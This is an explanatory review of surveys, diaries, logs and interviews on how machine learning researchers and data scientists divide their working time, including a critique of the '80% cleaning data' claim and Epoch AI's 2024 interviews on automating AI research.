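# How machine learning researchers spend their working time: surveys, interviews, logs and task lists

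## The jobs, the activities and the ways of measuring working time

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Machine learning researchers develop methods, write code to test them, run that code on large groups of processors and report the results. Surveys, interviews, computer records and lists of job tasks give some evidence of how they divide their time among these activities, but most of it covers related occupations, mainly software developers. Very few studies have measured the working time of researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

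The central quantity is the time share, the fraction of a person's working hours that goes to one kind of activity. Time shares matter for judging how far AI could speed up research because a tool that makes one activity faster can save only the hours spent on that activity. If coding takes a fifth of the week, even a tool that did all of it instantly would free only a fifth of the week.

### Five jobs with blurred edges

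An academic researcher works at a university and fits experiments around teaching, supervising students and applying for grants. A research scientist in industry has fewer of those duties. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) describes a research scientist as someone who usually has a doctorate and a publication record, produces original ideas and also programs the experiments that test them. A research engineer builds and runs the code, data and computing systems that research experiments need. This can mean turning a published idea into working software or keeping a training run from crashing across dozens of processors. An applied machine learning engineer puts models into products, and so spends part of the week working on production systems and with product teams. A data scientist mostly analyses an organisation's own records to answer its questions, and may train models only occasionally.

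Job titles are a poor guide to how a person spends the week. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, an explainer on jobs in the field, gives the loose rule that scientists come up with ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments, but on some teams there is no difference. Piskala reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives all its technical staff the same title, and cites a research scientist at Meta whose job was mainly to write back-end software. Piskala worked from job descriptions and accounts of hiring, which show what employers look for but contain no data on working hours.

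Research engineers can spend their weeks differently even when they share a job title. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, who works on the first and largest stage of training a language model, lists designing, running and analysing experiments, and leading small projects independently. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is for people who train the company's production models. They respond to on-call incidents, trace hardware and network faults, and may work evenings and weekends during a launch. A survey of a London engineer during launch week would record different work from one a month later. Time use also varies with seniority. Among the eight people Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D*, the more senior spent less time on engineering and more on managing the people who did it.

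### From an idea to a written result

Owen divides the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, alongside communicating and studying other people's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly the same division. A hypothetical experiment shows how these activities fit into a week.

Ines, a research engineer, suspects that a small language model would learn more from the same amount of training if its training text had no duplicate web pages. On Monday morning she reads two papers on the subject and discusses the idea with a colleague. By lunch she has decided to train the same model twice, once on the full text and once on the text without duplicates, and compare the two on a test she picks in advance.

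She spends the afternoon writing a program that finds near-identical pages. On Tuesday it crashes at once, and she loses ten minutes. Then it runs without an error message but throws away nine-tenths of the text. It takes her until evening to find out that the program has been treating any two pages with the same navigation menu as copies. On Wednesday she submits both training runs to the cluster, a pool of processors that her whole department shares. They wait in a queue until six o'clock, and each needs ten hours to run. She looks at the progress charts before bed. In the morning one run has stopped because a processor failed, and she restarts it from its last saved copy. While it catches up, she reviews a colleague's code and goes to the team meeting.

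On Friday, Ines is puzzled to find that the model trained without duplicates scores better on the chosen test but worse at recalling facts. She reads its wrong answers, guesses that the model may need repetition to learn some facts, and plans a small experiment to check. This starts a new cycle within the old one, a pattern that Owen also found in real projects. She finishes the written result, a two-page note for the team, a week later than she had expected.

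### Active time and elapsed time

Suppose one of Ines's ten-hour training runs needs 40 minutes of her attention for the launch, a few checks and a last look at the output. The run's elapsed time, which is the clock time from start to end, including waiting, is ten hours. Its active human time, which excludes the time when only a machine is working, is 40 minutes.

A researcher who does three such runs in a 40-hour week spends two hours actively working on them, or 5% of the week. The runs themselves last 30 hours, equal to 75% of the working week. Two researchers with the same week may therefore give answers of "5%" and "three-quarters" if one counts only active time and the other counts the full length of the runs.

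If Ines works on something else during the remaining nine hours and 20 minutes of each run, that time belongs to the other activity. If she goes home, it falls outside working hours. If she watches the screen because nothing else can proceed, she is waiting. Some studies count waiting as a separate category, and others count it as part of running experiments.

Research still involves waiting when an AI system does it. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents that launched their own training runs spent between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time waiting for those runs and for their submissions to be graded. For people, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps from an instruction in ordinary language) have made waiting harder to define. A developer who works in one AI session while waiting for another could correctly be recorded as either waiting or working. The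 developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026) estimated that 45% of their coding now consists of several AI sessions side by side, and they usually opened another session because they were waiting for the first. One of them, with five or six sessions running, compared it to "full-time coding again".

### Ways of measuring

A recall survey asks people to estimate afterwards how they divided their time. It is cheap, can reach thousands of people, and covers work that leaves no trace on a computer. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, asked about the past working week, which evens out differences between days but is harder to remember than a shorter period. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) point out in *The overestimated workweek revisited* that respondents have to decide what counts as work, recall every episode of it and add up the lengths, all in a few seconds.

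In a time diary, people record their activities in order, during the day or soon after it. The entries must fill exactly 24 hours, so nobody can count an hour twice. People still forget things, and some write down what they usually do instead of what they did. Another method is to signal people at random moments and ask what they are doing right then. This relies very little on memory, but it interrupts the work, and it takes a great many signals to reliably estimate the share of time spent on a rare activity.

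Software logs don't rely on people's memory or interrupt their work, but they record only what happens in the software. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, cite an earlier finding that developers interact with their code editor for only 25% of their time, so an editor log misses most of the day. Their own study compared two years of editor logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62. In the logs, developers who used AI wrote and deleted far more code and switched context more often, whereas the survey respondents noticed a rise in productivity but little other change. The two groups were different people, and the 62 were what remained from 1,231 invitations, so some of the difference may come from who answered. Sergeyuk and colleagues also point out that an event log and a person's overall impression measure different things.

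Direct observation captures more detail. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used hand-labelled screen recordings of 74 programming tasks, with separate labels for waiting on AI output and for an idle screen. But someone whose screen is idle may be taking a coffee break or thinking hard. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem with tracking software, which cannot detect when someone is working on a problem away from the desk.

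Interviews can show why an activity takes a long time and what depends on it, but eight people are too few to estimate an average. A task inventory is a list of the tasks that make up a job. The best known is O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and skills each involves. An inventory is useful for checking whether a study has left out any tasks, but it doesn't show what share of time each task takes unless it includes ratings of how often or how long people do them.

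### How wrong recalled hours are

The best-studied error concerns total hours at work. Robinson and colleagues compared Americans' estimates of their working week with time diaries and concluded that the estimates were 5–10% too high. In *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, Frazis and Stewart (2014), economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, showed that the main table could not be right, because one set of average hours for men, women and everyone together implied that minus 14% of the sample was male. When they recalculated the table from the same surveys, the error ranged from 3.7 hours a week too many to 0.9 too few, depending on the question. People overestimated most when a survey about how they used their time asked for their "usual" hours. They underestimated slightly when a series of questions led them through the previous week, including time off and overtime, before asking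 for the total. On this evidence, people can recall their hours quite accurately if the questions help them remember.

There is also a trap in reading such comparisons. Robinson and colleagues found that the longer the week people report, the more they overstate it, and it is tempting to conclude that people who work long hours exaggerate more. Frazis and Stewart show why that does not follow. Write the reported hours as $h = h^* + e$, where $h^*$ is the true figure and $e$ the error. Then

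$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, e) = \mathrm{Cov}(h^*, e) + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

The last term is positive whenever people's errors differ. Reported hours and errors will therefore rise together even if true hours are unrelated to the error, because people who exaggerate are more likely to report long weeks. A researcher who reports 70 hours has probably overstated them, but the comparison cannot show whether researchers who really work 70 hours overstate more than others.

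Errors about single activities can be much larger than errors about the whole week, so they matter more for estimates of time shares than the 5–10% dispute does. In one American study that Robinson and colleagues describe, men estimated 23 hours of housework a week but recorded 10 in their diaries, and asking only about "yesterday" did not close the gap. *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) and *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) both say that developers spend about a quarter of their time on tests but believe they spend half. When people estimate all their activities one by one, the total tends to exceed the 168 hours in a week. Making people's percentages add up to 100 in a survey hides this double counting but does not correct it.

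### Where one activity stops and the next begins

Ines spent most of Tuesday finding out why her program threw away good text. She could call that coding, debugging, data preparation or analysis. A study has to count that time under one of these categories, and the choice can change the result more than any lapse in a respondent's memory.

Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, watched 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professional developers. They started the clock on debugging when an error appeared, when the developer said that the output was wrong or when the developer began to reproduce a reported fault, and stopped it when the fault was gone or the developer gave up. Their average sits far above the figures from earlier log studies:

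| What counts as debugging | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Using a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program (one log study) | 14% | active time in the code editor |
| Using a debugger (two further studies) | 0.9% and 3.9% | total time |
| Everything from the first sign of a fault to its repair or abandonment | 48% on average, range 13–95% | live-streamed session |
| Whatever developers themselves call debugging | 20–60% | working time |

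The logs give low figures because developers often debug without a debugger. When the developers in the videos wanted to see what was happening inside a program, they used a debugger only 30% of the time and otherwise had the program print messages. More detailed logs would only partly help, because editing code took up 38% of debugging time and 36% of ordinary programming time. Keystroke records look much the same for both, since the difference is in what the developer is trying to do. The 48% figure is also imperfect because some developers had set aside the whole session for a known fault. Those who were adding features averaged 40%.

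To interpret a figure for the share of time machine learning researchers spend debugging or coding, readers need to know which activities it includes. One of Owen's interviewees estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time if it includes everything after the first failure. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects surveys of software developers in which coding takes 11–16% of the week when debugging, code review and similar activities are counted separately. It also cites a study in which coding takes more than 60% because it includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

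The share of time spent on an activity also doesn't measure how much the activity matters. Six of Owen's eight interviewees called planning extremely important to a project, though their descriptions suggest that it takes little time. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an approximate record of one small project, in which AI agents wrote exam questions and a researcher ran the work for about 80 hours over ten days. Building, testing and running the software took 52.5% of those hours, but the record puts them in a single category that can't be split into coding, debugging and operation. Framing the research took 10%, or eight hours. In that time the researcher chose the hypothesis, the baseline for comparison and the condition for success, and a bad choice could have wasted the rest of the hours spent on the project.

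## Surveys of data miners and data scientists: how little time goes to building models

People trained models on company records long before large language models existed, and many of them called themselves data miners until the title "data scientist" spread from about 2009. In surveys of data miners and data scientists, building models takes between a seventh and a quarter of project time, and preparing the data usually takes about 40%.

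### Munson's survey of practitioners

Munson's *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps* draws on 57 usable survey responses collected between February 2010 and January 2011. Munson found respondents by word of mouth, on a question-and-answer forum and through three email lists. They worked in medicine, robot control, advertising, finance and many other areas. Thirty-four had completed one to three systems that relied on machine learning or data mining, 20 had completed more, and three had completed none.

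Each respondent chose one system and estimated what percentage of the team's time went to each of six steps. Munson told them to leave out computer time, so the answers cover only the time people spent actively working.

| Step | What it included | Median share of project time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Getting existing data into the analysts' hands | 20% |
| Preparing data | Combining sources, cleaning, handling missing values | 20% |
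| Changing the representation | Rescaling, selecting or reducing the features a model receives | 10% |
| Learning a model | Posing the problem, choosing or designing an algorithm, tuning its settings | 14% |
| Evaluating performance | Measuring accuracy and confidence | 10% |
| Studying the model | Understanding it, finding where its predictions are risky | 10% |

The median for model learning was 14%, so about half of the respondents gave a higher figure. The six medians add up to only 84%, which can happen because each comes from a different person's project. Few of the 57 projects looked like the table. In only four were the longest and shortest steps within 15 percentage points of each other. Usually one or two steps took much of the time and another took 5% or less.

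Munson's model-building category includes posing the problem, which other studies would call planning. Respondents complained that the list of categories had no place for project planning, publishing, persuading business users or fitting the model into a larger system. One person's six figures added up to only 27% for this reason, and Munson multiplied each by 3.7 to bring the total to 100%. Model building therefore probably took less than 14% of all the time people spent on these projects.

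Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, based his survey answers on a bank cheque reader that went into commercial use in 1996. Turning the research prototype into industrial-strength software took much of the time and the most people. Munson's list also had no entry for this work.

The main weakness, as Munson acknowledges, is that respondents chose whether to take part. Recruiting more volunteers from the same email lists would not remove this bias, though Munson takes some comfort from the size of the sample. The similar results of a separate survey are more reassuring. The firm Rexer Analytics surveyed 265 data miners, and in figures from 2008 that Munson reprints, they spent 36% of their time on accessing and preparing data, 20% on generating models, 20% on understanding the business problem, 15% on reports and presentations, and 9% on putting models to use.

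### What researchers published

Munson also sorted the 299 papers from two leading conferences of 2009, ICML for machine learning and KDD for data mining, by the step each one addressed. Far more papers addressed learning algorithms than any other step, though a good number of ICML papers dealt with representations, and at KDD every step accounted for at least 5% of papers. Munson did the sorting alone, after a quick look at each paper, and warns readers not to trust the exact percentages. Of the practitioners, 84% likewise thought that the research community put "lots" of energy or an "enormous" amount into learning models.

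Munson counted researchers' topics, not their hours, so the counts don't show that researchers spend their days building models while practitioners clean data. Someone who publishes a new learning algorithm has also had to find test data, write and debug code, run older methods for comparison and write the paper, but all of that work is counted once, under "learning algorithms". If Ines, the research engineer in the earlier example, published her experiment on duplicate web pages, it would probably count as a paper on data preparation, even though she spent much of her time reading, launching training runs and working through wrong answers.

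The mismatch also doesn't show that researchers were studying the wrong things. Munson attributes it to researchers looking for methods that work on many problems, whereas a practitioner has to solve one, and much of the trouble with data is specific to that one. But Munson also argues for more research on difficulties that many projects share, such as missing values and outliers. Collecting and preparing data took 40% of project time, so better methods might save a lot of time, but nobody in the survey estimated how much. The respondents' ratings of importance don't help much here, because 51 of the 57 rated at least four of the six steps important or critically important.

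### Later and larger surveys

Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Data Scientists in Software Teams*, surveyed people who work with data at Microsoft. They invited 2,397 employees, of whom 793 replied and 532 answered the question about time. Three-quarters of the invitations went to people who had merely joined mailing lists on data science or machine learning, and only 38% of those who replied belonged to the data science discipline. *Appendix to Everything You Wanted to Know About Data Scientists in Software Teams* (Begel, DeLine and Zimmermann, 2016) reproduces the full questionnaire, which asked "roughly how many hours per week" people typically spent on each of 12 activities. One activity was work unrelated to data science, so the answers cover the whole week. There is no separate figure for model building, because statistics, machine learning and data mining all fall under "analyze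 data".

Kim and colleagues converted the hours into percentages and used an algorithm to group people with similar weeks:

| Group | People | Largest uses of time |
|---|---|---|
| Polymaths | 156 | Spread across most activities |
| Data preparers | 122 | Querying databases 24.5%, preparing data 19.6% |
| Data evangelists | 71 | Discussing data with others 23.0%, presenting results 12% |
| Fifty-percent moonlighters | 63 | Work unrelated to data science 46.5% |
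| Data shapers | 33 | Preparing data 27.0%, analysing it 25.7% |
| Twenty-percent moonlighters | 32 | Work unrelated to data science 80.9% |
| Platform builders | 27 | Building systems that collect data 48.5% |
| Data analyzers | 24 | Analysing data 49.1% |
| Insight actors | 4 | Acting on results 57.1% |

An average for "data scientists at Microsoft" would describe few of these people, although the groups were bound to differ in how they divide their time because the algorithm sorted people by it. The data shapers look most like machine learning researchers. More than half have a doctorate, and they are more likely than their colleagues to know machine learning and to work on speech and on ranking search results. They spend slightly more time preparing data than analysing it.

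Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, surveyed a far larger group in 2018. It asked about a typical project "at work or school", and the answers had to add up to 100%, according to the wording on Baselight, a site that hosts the data. Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects* (2019) gives results for over 23,000 people. They spent about 40% of project time gathering and cleaning data, and 20% building and selecting models. Research scientists spent 20% on cleaning alone, compared with 27% for data analysts. A blog post, *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020), gives much lower figures from the same survey, about 11% for gathering and 15% for cleaning. The gap is too wide to be due to rounding, so the 40% figure is less reliable than the sample size suggests.

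In three successive years, Anaconda, a company that distributes Python software for data work, asked people how they spent their working time. In *2020 State of Data Science* (2020), which had 2,360 respondents, loading and cleaning data took 45% of working time on average. For *State of Data Science* (2021), the company recruited respondents through social media, its website and its email list, and asked what percentage of their time they spent on each of seven tasks "relative to the other tasks on this list". Only 11% of the people in the 2021 survey, or roughly 465, gave data scientist as their main job, so most of the 2,030 answers to this question must have come from people in other jobs. Anaconda nevertheless presents the answers as how data scientists spend their time.

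The seven averages for 2021 add up to 106%, which is also too far from 100% to be explained by rounding. The shares listed in Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022) add up to 93%. Anaconda reports that selecting, training and deploying models fell from 35% to 26% of the total between the two years. This fall is weak evidence of a trend, because scaling both totals to 100% cuts it roughly in half and the respondents may have differed between the years.

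| Survey | Answers | Getting and preparing data | Building models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rexer Analytics, 2008 | 265 | 36% | 20% |
| Munson, 2010–11 | 57 | 40% (two medians added) | 14% |
| Kaggle, 2018 | over 23,000 | about 40% | 20% |
| Anaconda, 2021 | 2,030 | 39% | 24% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | 1,966 | 38% | 18% |

The Anaconda figures in the last column cover selecting and training models but not deploying them. The 18% for 2022 comes from *Data Scientists on Data Science*, a news summary of the survey. All these questionnaires except the one for Kim and colleagues' study leave out most work outside projects, such as email, hiring and general meetings. If someone spends 60% of the week on projects and 20% of project time on models, model building takes 12% of the week.

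*Data Science*, part of the 2022 developer survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked how many hours a week people spend training models. Most chose 20 hours or fewer, and almost a third chose five or fewer. The options went up to "more than 100 hours", and JetBrains notes that the answers may include runs that continue overnight. JetBrains takes the result as a sign that training is a small part of data science work, but the answers can't confirm this, because some people may have counted all the time a model was training and others only the time they were actively working on it.

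### Where the 80% claim comes from

All these surveys contradict the much better-known claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data. *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* traced one chain of citations from an IBM marketing page to a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* post, then to an IBM blog, and finally to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold help with cleaning and labelling data.

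CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* has a chart of "What data scientists spend the most time doing", which gives 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting data sets, or roughly 80% together. The 60% is a share of the about 80 people surveyed, not of their time, because the text below the chart explains that "3 out of every 5 data scientists" spent the most time on cleaning. Gil Press's version in *Forbes*, which Guess quotes in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, instead says that data scientists "spend 60% of their time" on cleaning and organising.

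If the activity with "the most time" is the one that takes more time than any other, CrowdFlower's result is compatible with an average share of time spent on cleaning anywhere from about 10% to almost 80%. The chart has six categories, so a person who divided the week almost evenly could name cleaning after spending about 17% of the time on it. If everyone in the 60% who named cleaning were like that, and nobody else did any, the average would be about 10%. At the other extreme, the 60% might do nothing but clean, and the remaining 40% might spend just under half their time on it, which gives an average of almost 80%.

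The 80% figure is also older than the survey, and none of the early figures comes with a measurement. CrowdFlower mentions a *New York Times* estimate of "up to 80%". The newspaper's Steve Lohr had written in 2014 of 50% to 80%, and the passage quoted in Thoughtworks' *Let Data Scientists be Data Mungers* attributes this to "interviews and expert estimates". Dasu and Johnson, data analysts at AT&T Labs, gave 80% from their own experience in *Exploratory Data Mining and Data Cleaning* (2003), but their figure covered exploring the data as well as cleaning it. An abstract for *Data Preparation for Data Mining* credits the software company SPSS with estimates in 2002 of between 60% and over 80%. Munson also cites a 1996 conference paper that put model building at 15–25% of the overall effort but gave no data for it. That would leave about 80% for everything else, including evaluation and deployment.

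The survey result closest to 80% comes from a poll of readers of the data mining newsletter KDnuggets. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *Poll Results*, reports that 187 people answered and that the median for data cleaning and preparation was around 65–70% of project time. A quarter chose the top band, 80–100%. The poll asked only about preparation, and people tend to guess too high when they estimate one activity at a time. In surveys that asked respondents to divide their time among several tasks, preparation took 36–45%. Munson's survey figure rises to 50% if it includes his step for changing the representation, which many people would call preparation.

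So 80% may be right for some projects, but it has little support as an average for data scientists. *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* also disputes the usual conclusion that this time is wasted on work beneath a data scientist's skills, because analysts come to understand data by handling it. One of Munson's respondents made a similar point, listing understanding and fixing the data among the most important steps in building a real system.

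Similar figures continue to appear. SalesTechStar's *Organizations Could Unlock $20,000+ Savings Per Data Analyst with Streamlined Workflows* reports a survey, made with The Harris Poll, in which data analysts spent 22% of their day generating insights and 78% on preparation, validation, finding their way around tools and "other tasks". The 78% covers too many activities to show how much time any one of them took. *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* (2025), a survey of 1,400 analysts, is more specific. Analysts in the UK, who reported the most time on collecting and preparing data, put it at 11.29 hours in a typical week. That is 28% of a 40-hour week, well below the shares of project time in older surveys, but those surveys covered a different occupation and asked a different question.

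The Anaconda breakdowns of 2020–2022 are out of date because they predate coding agents. In a later edition, Anaconda's *State of Data Science Report*, 67% of respondents were using AI to clean, visualise and analyse data. Data preparation may now take a smaller share of their time, or they may prepare more data.

### Business data and research on large models

Most of the people in these surveys do different work from researchers at an AI company. Business Over Broadway's *Who Does the Machine Learning and Data Science Work* describes a survey of over 19,000 data professionals. Nearly two-thirds of them analysed data to influence product or business decisions, and only a quarter did research to advance machine learning. The scale differs too. Most of JetBrains' respondents did their data science on local computers, whereas researchers train large language models on clusters they may have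 to queue for.

Researchers also have different problems with data. The Microsoft employees complained about records scattered across systems, missing documentation and other teams that controlled access. One of Munson's respondents had spent a lot of time "bugging people in the field" to send in their logs. An academic who tests a method on a public benchmark can skip nearly all of this. A researcher who assembles training text for a language model can't, but much of that work is deciding which text to keep, which may take experiments. The 40% for getting and preparing data could therefore be far too high for one researcher and about right for another.

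LeCun's cheque reader is probably a better guide than the averages, although it is a single project from the 1990s. The system learned its own features from the data, as large language models do, so LeCun reported that the team did not need to spend effort finding a good representation. Software engineering took up much of the time. A research engineer who spends a week keeping a training run going, or making it faster, would have trouble finding a category for that work in Munson's, Kaggle's or Anaconda's list.

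None of the lists has a category for coding either. People write code to clean data, train models, evaluate them and draw charts, so coding is spread across nearly every row of Munson's table. A coding agent could help with all six steps, so it might save more than the 14% of time spent on model building.

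## Eight AI researchers describe their work: the Epoch AI interviews of 2024

Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked eight AI researchers and engineers to walk through a typical day. This let them mention activities that a questionnaire might not list. The UK government's AI Safety Institute funded the study, which was published in August 2024. Its main purpose was to find out which parts of AI research might be automated, so its findings on researchers' time are partly a by-product. The participants described planning as vital but quick, and engineering and debugging as slow.

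### Eight people, an hour each

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. They also needed a background in designing new architectures or algorithms, improving models after their main training, or developing large models. Owen found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals.

Three of the eight worked at large industry labs or had recently left one. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had helped develop large language models, three mainly by training them and one by evaluating finished models. Two described their jobs as more management than hands-on work. The study therefore includes very few people who had trained large models at a leading company, although readers often want to know how such people spend their time.

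Each interview lasted an hour. The script set aside 10 to 20 minutes for the participant's daily work and about as long for predictions about automation. It allotted 20 to 40 minutes to two test tasks for AI systems and the rest to how to design such tests. If Owen kept to the script, the descriptions of daily work come from less than three hours of conversation in total.

Owen then used thematic analysis, a standard method for interviews. Owen identified themes in the answers to each question, labelled each participant's answers with them, and went through the material again for themes that came up elsewhere. The method produces counts such as "six participants emphasised planning". It is hard to tell from these counts how many participants held a view, because someone who didn't mention a subject may not have thought of it.

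### The workflow

Owen took the basic loop of experiments and results from an earlier paper on AI agents and used the interviews to divide it more finely. P1 to P8 refer to the participants.

| Stage | Activity | Example from an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Working out which problem is important and where there is room for progress (P1) |
| | Detailed planning | Setting up an experiment whose two possible outcomes favour different hypotheses (P4) |
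| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Starting with a very simple version and gradually adding complexity (P3) |
| | Performance engineering | Writing a correct version, timing it and working on the slow parts (P8) |
| | Debugging | Finding out why a saved model fails to load (P5) |
| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Keeping a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run (P4) |
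| | Monitoring training runs | Making sure that experiments don't die because of a fault in the cluster (P5) |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Tracing most of a model's errors on one subtask to a single behaviour (P2) |
| Throughout | Communication | Dealing with questions that are holding up a project (P4) |
| | Studying other work | Checking in a short literature review that an idea is new (P3) |

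Owen's "designing experiments" includes nearly all the programming, and "running experiments" covers only scheduling and supervision. Anyone who takes "designing" in its usual sense would mistake weeks of coding for planning.

Prototype engineering may start from an empty file. P8, for instance, would see a big model do something odd and try to reproduce it in the simplest possible example. Performance engineering also involves writing code, but it usually means changing a mature program to improve something measurable, such as its speed.

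Six participants talked about communication, mostly informal conversation within a project. They often mentioned papers and documentation as an afterthought, and P3 called writing the paper the easiest part. Seven participants mentioned studying other people's work, typically at the start of a project.

As in Ines's week, a whole research cycle can take place inside a single stage. In P5's debugging example, the team knows that a saved model isn't loading properly, but not why. P5 first trains on a single machine, without splitting the work across processors, and compares the result with what a correct program should produce. If that works, P5 puts the other parts back one at a time until the fault returns. Each step has a hypothesis, an experiment and a result to interpret, so P5 goes through the full cycle several times while debugging. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging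 to implement UL2, a fairly complex method for training language models. Sometimes an unexpected result turns out not to be a fault, and it changes the research question.

### Quick planning, slow engineering

P3 said early decisions matter so much because if the topic is uninteresting or unimportant, the rest of the project will be too. Planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments, so Owen says only that it seems quick "to the extent that" it has dedicated time. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming.

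Owen published two versions of the findings, which differ on how much engineering senior people do. According to the shorter one, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), engineering was a core part of the work "in all cases", even for senior people. According to the full report, it was a core part "in most cases", and senior people did less of it. The full report's account is more plausible, since two of the eight mainly managed. P6 said that people in AI who don't do engineering themselves almost always manage people who do, which offers a way to reconcile the two versions.

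The scale of the experiments made a bigger difference. Only two participants described running experiments as a substantial job, and both were directly involved in large-scale training. P4 had to keep a spreadsheet up to date and consult the scheduler's documentation to submit jobs. P5 said that much of this work, such as dealing with problems in large clusters, would never appear in a research paper. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned such work. An average over all eight would understate the time it takes people who train large models and overstate it for everyone else.

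A second set of interviews, conducted in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), supports part of this picture. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies said that coding time usually limits small experiments. They said large runs lose little time to bugs because researchers have usually removed them at a smaller scale. Forethought found the five through its own professional networks and calls the sample small and biased, so these interviews are only weak additional evidence.

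Eight interviews are too few to show precisely how researchers in general spend their time. Even if the eight were a random sample, a unanimous answer would give a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100% for the share of all researchers who agree, so more than a third could still disagree. For an answer that six of the eight gave, the interval would be 35% to 97%. The eight were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, it would be surprising if engineering took little of most researchers' time, because people in such different jobs all described it as slow.

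The claim that planning is quick is much weaker, because people also plan while they code. P8 argued that when the work is new, writing the code yourself and "seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing good research. When Ines repaired her program for finding duplicate pages, she also had to decide what should count as a duplicate. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and two planning separately. Planning then takes 5% of the week, or 17.5% if a quarter of the coding time also goes to decisions about the research. The interviews don't show which case applies.

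Forethought's interviewees had the same difficulty, noting that "bug" could include an experiment that worked perfectly but answered a misguided question. On that definition, poor planning causes some of the time lost to bugs.

### Two test tasks

In the second half of each interview, Owen showed the participant two tasks from tests then under development and asked how much of their time an AI system could save if it could do such work on its own.

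In the first task, the AI system would implement a well-defined experiment. It would start with a working language model, replace its attention with sparse attention, train it further and report how well it performed. Attention relates each piece of a text to the others, and sparse attention relates each piece to only some of them, which saves computation. Five of the eight researchers said that a system able to do this kind of work would significantly speed up AI research. The other three expected little effect, and P8 thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

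The second task was to fix an error in a program that used CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics processors. The error occurred because operations running at the same time interfered with one another. Six participants said that a system able to debug errors like this would meaningfully help research, and six stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty. Three said that an explicit error is probably easier to fix than a program that runs but behaves wrongly, and P8 said help with the second kind would be "infinitely more useful". Three participants, possibly including some of the same people, thought that even help with fairly easy bugs could make a significant difference.

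The two participants who saw little value in either task were also the two most pessimistic about automation in general. Both objected that real research depends on harder, more open-ended work. Owen points out that they may have expected the same technical progress as the other participants but doubted that it would matter for research.

### Where "half of working hours" comes from

Owen writes that AI agents able to do these two tasks might automate half of researchers' current working hours. The full report attributes this to "some participants' descriptions" of their work, while the shorter version refers only to "example descriptions". Six people predicted a substantial effect, but not necessarily one that large, since "half or more" of their hours is Owen's example of what a substantial effect could mean.

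The quotations that support this claim include only two percentages. P4 said that a system able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of P4's time. Such a system would have suited P4 unusually well, because P4 had spent about a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention. P3's 70% for debugging was a share of coding time, not of the whole week. If P3 coded for 40% of the week, debugging would take 28% of it, and P3 would have to code for 71% of the week for debugging alone to take half.

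The estimates were far apart. P8's five days in a three-month project is about 8% of the working days, compared with P4's 60%. "Half" is a reasonable summary of what the more optimistic participants thought, but it isn't an average, and nobody calculated it by adding up hours. Most participants were reluctant to put any number on debugging.

The figure also comes from a hypothetical question about savings. Someone who spends 60% of the week implementing experiments would save less than that if they had to spend time checking the AI's work. All four participants who discussed reliability raised this problem. One also warned that if an agent reported that a new design had failed, it would be hard to know whether the design was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

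### The forecasts of 2024, two years later

Owen asked participants what AI would do in the next five years, to 2029. Two expected it to help with easier programming but do little for research. Four expected steadily better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two expected researchers to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have an agent write the code and run it. Most said they had little confidence in their predictions.

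The predictions of the two most optimistic participants have turned out to be closest, and well before 2029. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Owen's first test task was meant to detect this ability. The article also describes a debugging case much harder than Owen's second task. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

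One of the pessimists, P1, called a productivity gain of 20–50% an optimistic upper limit for an AI assistant. In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams compared their output using the company's latest model with what they would produce without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but it would have to be far lower to fall within P1's limit. However, P1 was talking about an assistant working alongside a person, and also said that autonomous agents might bring a sudden acceleration.

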